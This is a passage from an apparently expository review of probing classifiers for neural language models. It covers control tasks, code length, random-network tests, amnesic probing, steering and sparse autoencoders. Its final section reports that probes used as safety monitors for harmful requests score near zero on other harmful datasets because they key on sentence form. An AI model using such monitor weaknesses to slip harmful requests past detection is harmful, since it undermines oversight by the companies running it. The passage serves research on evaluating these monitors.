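| ELMo layer | Accuracy: real tags | Accuracy: control | Code length: real tags | Code length: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no context) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

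At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random labels than on the real tags. This is possible because a word always has the same random label, while its real tag can depend on context, which layer 0 does not include. The code is still longer for the random labels, at 302 kilobits compared with 173 for the real tags. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on this layer. Accuracy was higher on the random labels in eight of them, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

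Code length also separated ELMo's first and second layers more clearly than accuracy did. The first layer was more accurate with one random seed (97.48% to 97.31%) and the second with another (97.48% to 97.38%), but the first consistently had the shorter code. Selectivity had been higher for the second layer. The measures disagree because selectivity rises when a layer makes words hard to identify, whereas the code length for the real tags depends only on how easily a probe learns those tags. Code length is therefore the more direct measure of which layer makes parts of speech easier to read.

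Voita and Titov also tried a variational code, which directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and removes unnecessary units. On layer 1, it kept 55 and 35 of the 1,000 units in the two hidden layers for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones. The two codes gave similar results, although one measures the size of the probe and the other measures how much data it needs.

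They then used code length to repeat the edge-probing study's comparison of ELMo with a version whose weights were random above the trained layer 0. The table gives online code lengths in kilobits, and its last two columns are for the first layer above the word vectors.

| Task | Layer 0 | Random layer 1 | Trained layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 462 | 294 | 192 |
| Constituents | 1,149 | 1,081 | 570 |
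| Dependencies | 175 | 106 | 74 |

Voita and Titov emphasise the trained network's advantage, which is clear in every row. But the random layer provides 62% of the reduction in codelength from layer 0 for parts of speech and 68% for dependencies, though only 12% for constituents.

Description length still depends on the probe's design, the training procedure and the number of examples, so a length in bits means little unless it is compared with others measured using the same setup.

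### Testing against random networks

The revised version of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, the 2025 paper named after the brain scan of a dead fish, proposes using the comparison with random networks as a formal statistical test. It first shows how easy it is to get a false result. The researchers ran 300 sentences from IMDB film reviews through a BERT with random weights and averaged each sentence's word vectors. Some directions in these averages correlated with the reviewers' sentiment at $p < 0.05$, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance.

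Correcting for multiple comparisons removes the correlations, but the probe's success may be real. Even random vectors differ from word to word, so the average vector for a sentence depends on whether it contains "awful" or "wonderful", and a probe can learn which sentiment these words imply. Its success would therefore not show that BERT had learned about sentiment.

The proposed test compares the trained network's score with the scores of $B$ networks that have the same design but random weights:

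$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as high}}{B + 1}$$

If four of 100 random networks match the trained one, for example, $\hat{p} = 5/101 \approx 0.0495$. The smallest possible value with 100 networks is 0.0099. If researchers test each of twelve layers, the Bonferroni correction requires a value below about 0.0042, so they need at least 239 random networks.

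The paper applies the test by comparing trained BERT-base with 100 random networks. For sentiment, with linear probes and 1,000 sentences, every layer of BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random networks. This is surprising because Zhang and Bowman's trained networks had their largest advantage when the probe had few examples. BERT's advantage did grow in the later layers, and a non-significant result doesn't show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. For parts of speech, with 500 sentences, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks. According to the paper, the other layers still contain this information, but much of it can be read from the word vectors and survives the random layers.

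Researchers can randomise a network in several ways, and the choice affects what the test can show. The paper's suggestions include randomising only some layers, using partly trained networks, and applying a random rotation to the activations. A rotation would be useless for testing a linear probe, since it doesn't change what such a probe can read.

In the last experiment, linear probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M, a small language model. The random versions kept the trained word embeddings and had random weights only in the layers above. The probe explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates from the embeddings alone ($R^2 \approx 0.45$), and about 38% after the random layers. Probes did slightly better on the trained layers than on the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was about 25 standard deviations of the random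 scores. The model had therefore learned to represent location beyond what its embeddings contained. But much of the geographic information was already in the embeddings, and Gupta's group had found such information in word embeddings in 2015.

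## Does the network use the information that a probe finds?

Even if none of a probe's score comes from the probe's own ability to learn the task, the score shows only a correlation between the network's activations and a property, because researchers train the probe separately from the network. Belinkov notes that early work largely assumed that the network also uses the information.

### Tense in translation

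An early warning came from a machine translation paper, *Investigating 'Aspect' in NMT and SMT* (Vanmassenhove, Du and Way, 2017). It studied a distinction that English can leave unstated. In French, "he ran" can be "il a couru", which presents the run as completed, or "il courait", which presents it as ongoing. A translation network has to choose between these tenses using clues elsewhere in the sentence, such as "all the time".

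Vanmassenhove and colleagues trained a probe, a logistic regression, to predict the tense of the French reference translation from the network's vector for the English sentence. The probe was right for 90.95% of 2,000 test sentences, compared with 64.55% for always choosing the more common tense. The network's translations had the right tense only 79.05% of the time. For Spanish, the probe was right 87.05% of the time and the translations 57.70%. Vanmassenhove and colleagues concluded that the decoder loses some of the information.

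Their detailed counts suggest a smaller gap. The French translations used the wrong one of the two tenses in only 143 sentences. The other 276 translations counted as wrong must have used neither tense, or a verb form that the automatic check did not recognise. The probe could only choose between the two tenses, and among the translations that used one of them, 92% used the right one, so the network did about as well as the probe. A gap of four or five points remains on two of the three harder test sets. The Spanish translations often used a third past tense, which probably explains much of the larger gap there.

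Other studies found similar mismatches. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) trained a network to predict Basque word endings and found that its states largely contained the necessary information even when it chose the wrong ending. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) compared a linear probe with a language model's own yes-or-no answer in the same run, and found that models can encode which of two things causes the other without expressing it in their answers. But Belinkov cites a 2021 study by Charles Lovering and colleagues in which networks were more likely to make predictions consistent with a property if it was easy to extract.

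### Properties that a task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a network encodes a property that is useless for its task. The task was to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They selected only sentence pairs from a large dataset in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Since tense never varied, it could not help a network choose an answer. They made a similar dataset with only singular subjects and another with only singular objects, and trained other networks on ordinary pairs for comparison.

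They then trained MLP probes on the networks' sentence vectors, using separate sentences in which the property did vary. The table gives the probes' accuracy for one design, an LSTM that averages its hidden states. Guessing gives 50%.

| Property | Network trained on ordinary pairs | Network trained on pairs where the property never varied |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
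| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

The restricted training made almost no difference. Much of the information came from the pretrained word embeddings the networks started with. On the full dataset, accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4% when the same kind of network started with random embeddings instead. But even with random embeddings, the restricted and ordinary networks gave similar results, all above 50%.

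The automatic method for identifying tense agreed with the standard labels only 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably remained in the restricted datasets. Ravichander and colleagues therefore built an artificial task, in which a network had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, "a" or "b". They inserted a "c" at a random later position in half the strings. A probe could detect the "c" with accuracy well above chance, though the "c" was irrelevant to the answer. Smaller networks did the task equally well, but the probe did worse on them, so spare capacity may be one reason networks keep information they don't need.

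Ravichander and colleagues consider a negative result more informative than a positive one. If a network performs its task just as well after a property is removed from its representations, it does not need that property for the task. Testing this requires deliberately changing the representation, which is called an intervention.

### Following the probe's gradient

Mario Giulianelli and colleagues had already used probes to guide an intervention in *Under the Hood*, their 2018 study of subject–verb agreement in an LSTM. They first borrowed a method from neuroscience, the temporal generalisation matrix, in which they trained a probe at each word from the subject to the verb and tested every probe at every position. Probes trained at the subject did poorly at later words, while those trained on the words in between worked fairly well at each other's positions. The network therefore seemed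 to store grammatical number in one form at the subject and another form afterwards. In sentences where the network later chose the wrong verb, the probes were already less accurate at the subject, before any misleading noun had appeared.

Giulianelli and colleagues therefore intervened just after the subject. They used probes to predict the verb's number from the hidden states and memory cells, then moved these activations slightly in the direction that reduced the probes' error. If a logistic-regression probe with weights $w$ gives "plural" a probability of $p$, the usual form of this step is

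$$h' = h + \eta\,(y - p)\,w$$

where $y$ is 1 for a plural and 0 for a singular, and $\eta$ controls the size of the step. They set $\eta$ to 0.5. If the subject is plural and $p$ is 0.4, for example, the activations move by $0.3w$. The network then reads the rest of the sentence as usual.

The network's accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on natural sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense sentences with the same structure. Its predictions for the other words hardly changed. Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that the probes had found features the network uses.

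The first gain amounts to three more correct answers, since the test had only 41 natural sentences. The second amounts to 18 more out of 369. The intervention also used the correct answer, so it did not make the network better at working out agreement by itself. Even so, a change at the subject affected the choice of verb several words later, and a random disturbance would not be expected to favour the correct form.

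### Removing a property by projection

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed a property instead of correcting it. If BERT predicts words less accurately without information about parts of speech, it was presumably using that information. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear probe for the property and then removes the probe's direction from every vector:

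$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

After this step, $w \cdot h' = 0$ for every word, so the probe gives every word the same answer.

Suppose a network represents each word with two numbers. A probe with weights $w = (1, 1)$ adds them and classifies the word as a noun if the sum is positive.

| Word | Class | Vector | Sum | Vector after projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | noun | (3, 1) | 4 | (1, −1) |
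| idea | noun | (1, 3) | 4 | (−1, 1) |
| eat | verb | (−1, −3) | −4 | (1, −1) |
| know | verb | (−3, −1) | −4 | (−1, 1) |

For "dog", $w \cdot h$ is 4 and $\|w\|^2$ is 2, so the projection subtracts 2 from each number. "Dog" and "eat" end up at the same point, as do "idea" and "know". No probe of any kind could now distinguish the nouns from the verbs, but the concrete words still differ from the abstract ones.

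After one projection, other directions in BERT's 768-dimensional space usually still reveal the property. INLP therefore trains a new probe on the projected vectors, removes its direction too, and repeats this until a probe's accuracy is at most one percentage point above the majority baseline. If the property has many classes, each round removes one direction per class.

Elazar and colleagues did this to the output of BERT-base's last layer, then passed the altered vectors to the step that predicts the word. BERT could see the word in this experiment, so its accuracy on the unaltered vectors was about 94%. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

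| Property | Probe's accuracy (majority baseline) | Directions removed | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
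| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Removing the first four properties hurt word prediction more than removing random directions did. Removing phrase boundaries did no damage, even though a probe could identify them well. BERT may use them only in earlier layers. Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between the probe's accuracy and the loss in word prediction. But six properties are too few to rule one out, and the losses are hard to compare because the number of removed directions varies so much.

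When they hid the word from BERT, as in its training, the overall pattern was similar. Removing information about the 12 parts of speech lowered accuracy from 82.3% to 16.6% for determiners such as "a", but only from 42.9% to 34.3% for nouns. In some sentences, BERT predicted "rotate", "say" and "final" instead of "and", "of" and "a". We would expect these errors if BERT had lost information about word classes, so they are better evidence that the projection removed the intended information than the overall drop in accuracy is.

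### Why the two conclusions differ

Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that probes can find features a network uses. This is compatible with Elazar and colleagues' conclusion that a high probe score does not imply use. Giulianelli's group studied grammatical number, which the network almost certainly needed for agreement, and measured its effect on the one choice that depends on it. Elazar's group tested how six properties affected the prediction of all words, and found that four mattered.

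Researchers can move a representation towards the correct value to show that a direction can influence the output, and remove the direction to test whether the network depends on it.

A counterfactual representation is one that researchers have altered so that a property has a different value or none. According to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), a method proposed by Mycal Tucker and colleagues in 2021 can alter representations using any differentiable probe, including MLPs. Amir Feder and colleagues instead used adversarial training, guided by a causal diagram, to make a concept unrecoverable. Elazar and colleagues avoided adversarial training because it changes the network they wanted to study, and because earlier work had found that it doesn't remove all of the information.

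### What else does removal take away?

To remove grammatical relations, Elazar and colleagues deleted 738 of the 768 directions in BERT's representations, which must have destroyed much other information too. They tested for this by giving BERT the correct labels back as extra input and retraining the final step. Word prediction recovered fully for the 12 parts of speech, but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations.

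*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the experiments with two more precise methods. Mean projection removes one direction per class, the difference between the average vector for that class and the average for all the others. In the example above, the averages are (2, 2) for nouns and (−2, −2) for verbs, so mean projection would remove the same direction as the probe. LEACE is mathematically proven to remove all linear information about the property. The table gives word-prediction accuracy after removing each property and, in brackets, after removing an equal number of random directions.

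| Property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% (4.7%) | 79.5% (94.0%) | 86.8% (93.7%) |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 14.6% (4.9%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 71.0% (94.0%) |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 73.0% (90.2%) | 86.9% (94.1%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

With INLP, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property in two of the three cases. In this rerun, INLP removed 779 directions for grammatical relations and 765 for the 45 parts of speech, which left hardly anything. The newer methods support the original conclusion that BERT uses these properties, but their estimates of the effect are much smaller. Removing grammatical relations lowered BERT's accuracy by 87 points in the original study, 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not have the data to retest phrase boundaries, the original study's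 clearest case of information that a probe could find but BERT did not use.

A precise linear method can also remove too little. Suppose noun vectors have length 2, verb vectors have length 1, and both are spread evenly in all directions. Both classes then average to zero, so mean projection would change nothing, but an MLP could still separate them by length. The network's later layers are also nonlinear and might be able to do the same.

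BERT seems to recover some of the removed information. When Elazar and colleagues removed information about the 12 parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. When they removed it from the upper layers, accuracy fell by 17 to 46 points. BERT cannot always compensate, however. With the words hidden, later probes were only 33% to 42% accurate after removal from the second layer.

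Later layers can compensate for a removal, which makes it harder to tell which layers use a property. With the words visible, removing part-of-speech information lowered word-prediction scores most at layer 11 of 12, by 41 points. Elazar and colleagues thought this conflicted with the pipeline described by Tenney's group, which places parts of speech in the early layers. But an early layer has many layers after it that can make up for the removal, while layer 11 has only one. A small loss after early removal therefore doesn't show that the early layers don't use the property.

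*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) compared leading methods by how completely each changed the intended property and how little it changed other properties. Every method had a tradeoff between the two. Changing a property to a different value was more reliable than removing it, even when the two procedures were otherwise nearly identical. One possible reason is that sentences with plural subjects are common in training, while a vector with no grammatical number may be unlike any that the network processed there.

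### Do probe directions predict the effect of an intervention?

Recent studies of large language models often use steering, which adds a direction to the activations while the model runs. *Representation Without Control* (2026) argues that combining a probe with steering is a stricter test than using either alone.

Some probe directions pass this test. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) learned a direction for the correctness of answers from 200 questions and tested it on 617 others. Steering from one end of the range to the other changed the result by 9.1 percentage points, compared with −0.8 for a random direction and −0.3 for one at right angles to the learned direction. Further tests found a specific effect of at least four points in all six models.

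Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, investigated why the effects of steering vary so much. They measured how strongly a model expresses a concept by the total probability of next words associated with it. For a small step $v$, the change in this probability is approximately

$$\sigma_p(Jv)\;\sigma_p(r)\;\text{Corr}_p(r, Jv)$$

Here $Jv$ lists how much the step changes each possible next word's score, before the model turns the scores into probabilities. The vector $r$ has a 1 for each word linked to the concept and a 0 for every other word. The standard deviations $\sigma_p$ and the correlation weight each word by its current probability. Shafran and Geva call the three factors capacity (how much the step affects the output at all), responsiveness (how much room the context leaves for the concept) and alignment (whether the step favours the concept's words).

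Suppose the only possible next words are "cannot", with a probability of 0.2, and "can", with 0.8, and one unit of steering raises the score of "cannot" by 1. Both standard deviations are 0.4 and the correlation is 1, so the probability of "cannot" rises at a rate of about 0.16 per unit. In a context where "cannot" starts at 0.01, both standard deviations are about 0.1, so steering in the same direction raises its probability at a rate of only about 0.01 per unit, roughly a sixteenth as fast.

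Shafran and Geva tested 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Steering had 84% less effect when capacity was low and 95% less when responsiveness was low. When alignment was low, steering could make the model express the concept less. At any one time, the outputs were sensitive to only a few dozen directions, which varied with the context. The directions found by linear probes had only 38% more capacity than random ones, so part of what made the probes accurate had little influence on the output.

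They then trained "causal probes", restricted to the 128 most influential directions for each concept. Accuracy at detecting the concept fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, but the median steering score, which combines expression of the concept with fluency, improved by 17% to 118%, depending on the model. A slightly less accurate probe can therefore give a much better direction for steering. Successful steering shows that a direction can change the output, but the model may not rely on that direction when nobody intervenes.

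Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used ablation to address this second point. They studied a probe that predicts whether statements are true from the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. To break those activations into parts, they used a sparse autoencoder, an unsupervised model that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. The features closest to the probe's direction and those most important to the model's output overlapped by only about 12%. Ablating features in both groups reversed the model's answer in up to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for features found only by the probe and 1% for random features. In this model, the probe's direction included some features that the model used, but researchers could not identify them from the probe's weights alone.

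## Who probes large language models now, and for what?

Most of the probes described so far came from NLP researchers who wanted to know what a network had learned about language. By 2026, safety teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic were also training probes and testing whether they could detect dangerous requests. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a newer field, were training probes too.

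### From a workshop to a conference track

The first BlackboxNLP workshop took place in October 2018 at EMNLP, one of the two main NLP conferences. Its organisers, Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen (2019), report in *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* that they received 75 submissions and that more than 600 people at the conference signed up. Probing was only one of the methods presented, and it still had four names: auxiliary task, diagnostic classifier, probing and decoding. Other researchers changed a network's input to see how this affected its performance, built networks that were easier to interpret, or studied networks on simplified and formal languages.

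The best paper award went to Giulianelli's group, who had used probes to correct an LSTM's verb agreement. Alishahi and colleagues also warned, based on Zhang and Bowman's results with untrained networks, that the classifier itself may be doing the learning. Naomi Saphra and Adam Lopez avoided this risk by using SVCCA instead of probes. They compared a language model at different stages of its training with separate recurrent networks trained to label parts of speech, meanings and topics. The language model acquired information about parts of speech before information about meaning or topic.

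In 2020, ACL, the other main conference, created a track called "Interpretability and Analysis". According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many researchers in the area had struggled to find an audience until then.

In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) measured the influence of interpretability research, of which probing is only a part. The interpretability track at ACL and EMNLP grew from 90 papers in 2020 to 160 in 2023, faster than any other track they compared. They also built a citation graph of 185,384 papers. Among papers from the 2023 conferences, a randomly chosen interpretability paper has more citations than a randomly chosen machine translation paper 57.1% of the time. Most citations to interpretability papers came from outside the track, but this was also true of other tracks.

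They then surveyed 138 people, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability. Of these 138, 133 considered the research important. Most thought NLP would have progressed more slowly over the previous five years without it, but few thought progress would have been impossible. People who worked in the area rated its effect on progress lower than outsiders did. The survey probably attracted people who were already interested, and 41% of respondents were PhD students.

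In the survey by Mosbach and colleagues, respondents named 29 papers more than once as influences, and probing appeared in 24% of them. But of the 50 most-cited papers from outside interpretability research, 28 were not strongly influenced by any interpretability paper, according to the citation database's labels. In the survey, 31% of respondents thought interpretability research was unimportant for engineering large language models. The research seems to have influenced how researchers think about models more than how engineers build them. About a tenth of the comments on what the field lacked mentioned agreement on reliable methods.

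These figures leave out a lot of recent work. The starting set of papers came only from ACL and EMNLP, so it excluded the machine learning conferences and the blogs and forums where a second community had been publishing.

### The second community

Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 in a series of posts about image networks. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, he wanted to distinguish his approach from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's output. These methods dominated research on image networks, though many people had begun to distrust them. Olah and his colleagues instead studied circuits, small groups of connected units that perform a recognisable task.

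Several of them moved to Anthropic and turned to language models in 2021. They said they were trying to "reverse engineer the detailed computations performed by Transformers". Many of those who joined them came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning. They had become interested in the subject through arguments that language models might threaten human survival. They wrote mostly on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, and some opposed formal publication because it might help others build more dangerous systems. NLP researchers were often unaware of this work, and introductions to the new field often began their history of language model research in 2021 or 2022.

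Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the newcomers' work on language models, unlike their work on image networks, directly continued the goals and methods of NLP researchers. In 2023 one NLP researcher, Jacob Andreas, joked on social media that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". The newcomers looked for units with a single meaning, trained linear probes, and changed a model's output by adding vectors to its activations, much as the word2vec researchers had added vectors to complete analogies. They also repeated earlier debates, such as whether a correlation is enough to show what a unit does and how complicated a probe should be.

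One of the papers that drew complaints was by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and their colleagues. Belinkov called it important but said that it failed to engage with a large body of work from the previous five years. Their method, linear artificial tomography, builds on older techniques, which helps explain his frustration. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. The experimenter puts different texts into a template that asks how much of a concept, such as honesty, each one contains, and records the model's activations at the last word. Principal component analysis then finds the direction along which the differences between pairs of activations vary most. A supervised linear probe can replace this last step. Elman had applied principal component analysis to hidden states in 1991, and linear probes were common by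 2018. The template is newer because it works only with models that can follow instructions.

Saphra had presented work at the first BlackboxNLP workshop, so this history comes from one side of the dispute. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) reports the newcomers' reply that detailed mechanistic explanations gave deeper insight into how models behave. The best example is the explanation of the induction head, which even Saphra and Wiegreffe say went beyond earlier work. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer layer that carry out self-attention. When a model has read "A B A B A" and must predict the next symbol, one head lets each position record which symbol came just before it. A second head, at the final "A", looks for a position that follows an earlier "A", finds a "B" there and raises the probability of "B". This explanation showed how two heads work together,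 while earlier studies had described what single heads attend to.

A probe could show that the previous symbol is readable at each position, but not which head put it there or what uses it. Lakretz's group had given a similar explanation in 2019, when it traced the connections between an LSTM's syntax unit and its number units. The charge of repetition is therefore stronger for probing and steering than for circuits, which also influenced NLP researchers.

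The word "mechanistic" no longer separates the two groups. In its strictest sense, it applies only to work that provides evidence about causes inside the network, which would exclude a probe used alone. In a looser sense, it covers any study of a network's internals. Saphra and Wiegreffe found that people also use it for whatever the newer community produces, or for interpretability research in general. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka note that many researchers now classify probing as a mechanistic method, although probing is much older than the term.

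### Board games

As language models improved, researchers began to probe them for facts about what the text describes. An early example used Othello, a board game in which players place black and white discs and turn over their opponent's. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a GPT-style model on lists of legal moves, without showing it a board. They then trained probes to predict from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. MLP probes did this well, but linear probes did poorly.

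Bartoszcze and colleagues cite this result as evidence that complex representations can be highly nonlinear. It matters to them because many current methods assume that a model represents concepts as directions in its activations. They find much better support for a weak version of this assumption, that some concepts have directions, than for a strong version, that all of them do.

The Othello result turned out to depend on the labels. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe could read the board after all if it predicted whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. To see why, let $m$ be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let $t$ be 1 if black moves next and −1 if white does. The colour is then

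$$c = m \times t$$

where 1 means black and −1 means white. Even if a network represents both $m$ and $t$ as directions, no weighted sum of them gives their product. The discs form the same pattern as the four clusters of nouns and verbs in the first section, which no straight line can separate. A linear probe for colour therefore fails, although the network represents the board in a simple way. The first experimenters had labelled the squares as a spectator would see them, but the model represented them from the point of view of the player.

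The list of moves determines the board, so a powerful enough probe could work out the position from the moves alone. Li and colleagues therefore also changed the activations to represent a different position, and the model's predicted moves changed to fit it. This is stronger evidence that the model uses a representation of the board than the probe's accuracy is.

### Place, time and truth

In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark probed Meta's Llama 2 models for place and time. They gave the models place names and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the activations. They trained other probes to predict dates, such as when a historical figure died or a newspaper published a headline, and both kinds of probe worked well.

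The experiment closely resembles a 2015 one in which Gupta and colleagues predicted the coordinates of cities and countries from word2vec vectors. The main difference is that Llama computes its activations in many layers and can combine the words of a longer name. The 2023 study also covered many more kinds of places and probed for time as well as location.

We can't tell from the two sets of scores how much better the newer models represent geography, because the studies used different places and different measures. Gupta and colleagues reported errors in rank, while Gurnee and Tegmark mainly measured how much of the variation in the coordinates the probe explained. Some of a large model's success may come from its word embeddings, since the 2015 vectors already contained a good deal of geography. A fairer test would compare a model's layers with its own word embeddings and with random layers.

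Truth is harder to find in a word embedding, because it belongs to a whole statement. Researchers usually train a linear probe on true and false statements, like the one for Gemma-2 in Tiwari's ablation experiment. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues tried to find a direction for truth without labels. They turned each question into a pair of statements, one that answers "yes" and one that answers "no". If a classifier gives the two statements probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ of being true, these should add up to one, so training minimises

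$$\big(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The second term stops the classifier from always answering 0.5. With probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, the first term is 0 but the total is 0.25. With 0.9 and 0.2, the total is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

But swapping the two probabilities gives the same total, so the method doesn't identify which end of the direction means "true". Any other property that only one of the statements has, such as being something most people would agree with, would fit equally well. Bartoszcze and colleagues report that these classifiers can find directions for truth but still have trouble generalising. They also cite work in which changing activations along a direction for truthfulness improved models' scores on tests of whether they invent facts.

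### Do sparse autoencoders make better probes?

To avoid choosing properties in advance, researchers in mechanistic interpretability turned to sparse autoencoders, hoping that their features would have clearer meanings than single units. In the original version, the autoencoder turns an activation vector $h$ into a much longer list of features $z$, then tries to rebuild $h$ from it:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e) \qquad \hat{h} = W_d z + b_d$$

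ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the difference between $h$ and $\hat{h}$, with a penalty that keeps most features at zero for any one input. Training needs no labels, but someone has to work out afterwards what each feature means, usually by reading the texts that activate it.

If the features match the concepts a model uses, a probe should need only a few of them. It should then learn from fewer examples and be less easily misled by irrelevant details. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline had appeared on the front page or whether a named place in New York was in Manhattan. They used Gemma-2-9B and reproduced the main results with Llama-3.1-8B.

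For each task, they trained a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. They compared these probes with an ordinary logistic regression, an MLP and three other standard methods, all trained on the original activations. Every probe used the activations at the last word of the text and was scored by AUROC.

When researchers try many methods and settings on a task, one may score best by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore imagined a researcher who tries every available method, keeps the one that does best on validation data and then measures it on separate test data. They compared the results with and without autoencoder probes among the available methods. With plenty of balanced training data, the researcher who had autoencoder probes chose one for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score was slightly lower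 than without them.

They then made the tasks harder in ways that ought to favour the autoencoders:

| Difficulty | What they varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Little data | between 2 and 1,024 training examples | no average gain from autoencoder probes |
| Unbalanced classes | between 5% and 95% "yes" examples | no average gain |
| Wrong labels | up to half of the training labels flipped | no gain over logistic regression |
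| Changed test data | eight tasks with, for example, translated text or altered names | autoencoder probes often did worse than logistic regression |

A task about the phrase "living room" shows what went wrong in the last row. The best feature had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on their French translations. Its automatic description was "mentions of living rooms", but the feature did not respond to the French phrase. The description was therefore too broad, and English examples alone would not have shown this.

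Anthropic researchers had reported in 2024 that autoencoder probes did slightly better than ordinary ones. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that this may have depended on the choice of dataset or on a weak competitor. Autoencoder probes that read only the last word won on 2.2% of their tasks. When the autoencoder probes could use the highest value of each feature anywhere in the text, while ordinary probes still saw only the last word, they won 19.6% of the time on a sample of 60 tasks. The experimenters then gave the ordinary probes a way to use the whole text as well. An attention probe computes

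$$f = \sum_j \alpha_j \,(v \cdot h_j), \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{e^{q \cdot h_j}}{\sum_k e^{q \cdot h_k}}$$

where $h_j$ is the activation vector at word $j$. The learned vector $v$ scores each word, and $q$ decides how much each score counts. With this competitor, the autoencoders' share of wins fell to 8.7%.

The features did help find problems in the data. In a set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, one feature conflicted with many of the labels, and in those cases the label was often wrong. In a set of texts by people and by ChatGPT, the best features responded mainly to full stops. ChatGPT's texts were more likely to end with one, so a probe could succeed without detecting anything about the writing. But the experimenters also found both problems with an ordinary logistic regression, by looking at which texts it scored highest.

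This is good evidence against using current autoencoders to build accurate probes for known properties. It is weaker evidence about their other uses, since even a perfect list of a model's concepts might improve probing only a little. Autoencoders are attractive mainly because they can suggest properties nobody thought to label, which a comparison on 113 labelled tasks cannot test.

### Detecting harmful requests

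In these experiments, researchers used the probe to learn about the model. A probe can also serve simply as a detector. For example, a company that runs a language model can use one to tell whether someone is asking for help with a cyberattack.

Several groups had reported that probes could distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, reproduced this result and tested the probes on requests from other datasets. Each probe was a support vector machine that read the last layer at the last word. They trained it on harmless requests from the Alpaca instruction dataset and harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The table shows the percentage of requests the probes classified correctly for three of the seven models.

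| Model | Harmful training data | Same datasets | Dolly (all harmless) | HarmBench (all harmful) | AdvBench (all harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTailsEval | 100.0 | 79.2 | 16.5 | 21.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 89.8 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5 | 86.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.2 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
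| Qwen2.5-14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 84.0 | 30.5 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 89.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

Some of these probes score close to a detector that calls every request harmless, which would get 100% on Dolly and 0% on HarmBench and AdvBench. One plausible reason is that each class in the training data came from a single dataset. Alpaca is mostly instructions, while ForbiddenQuestions, as its name suggests, contains questions. A probe could tell them apart by sentence form, and would then classify a harmful instruction as harmless.

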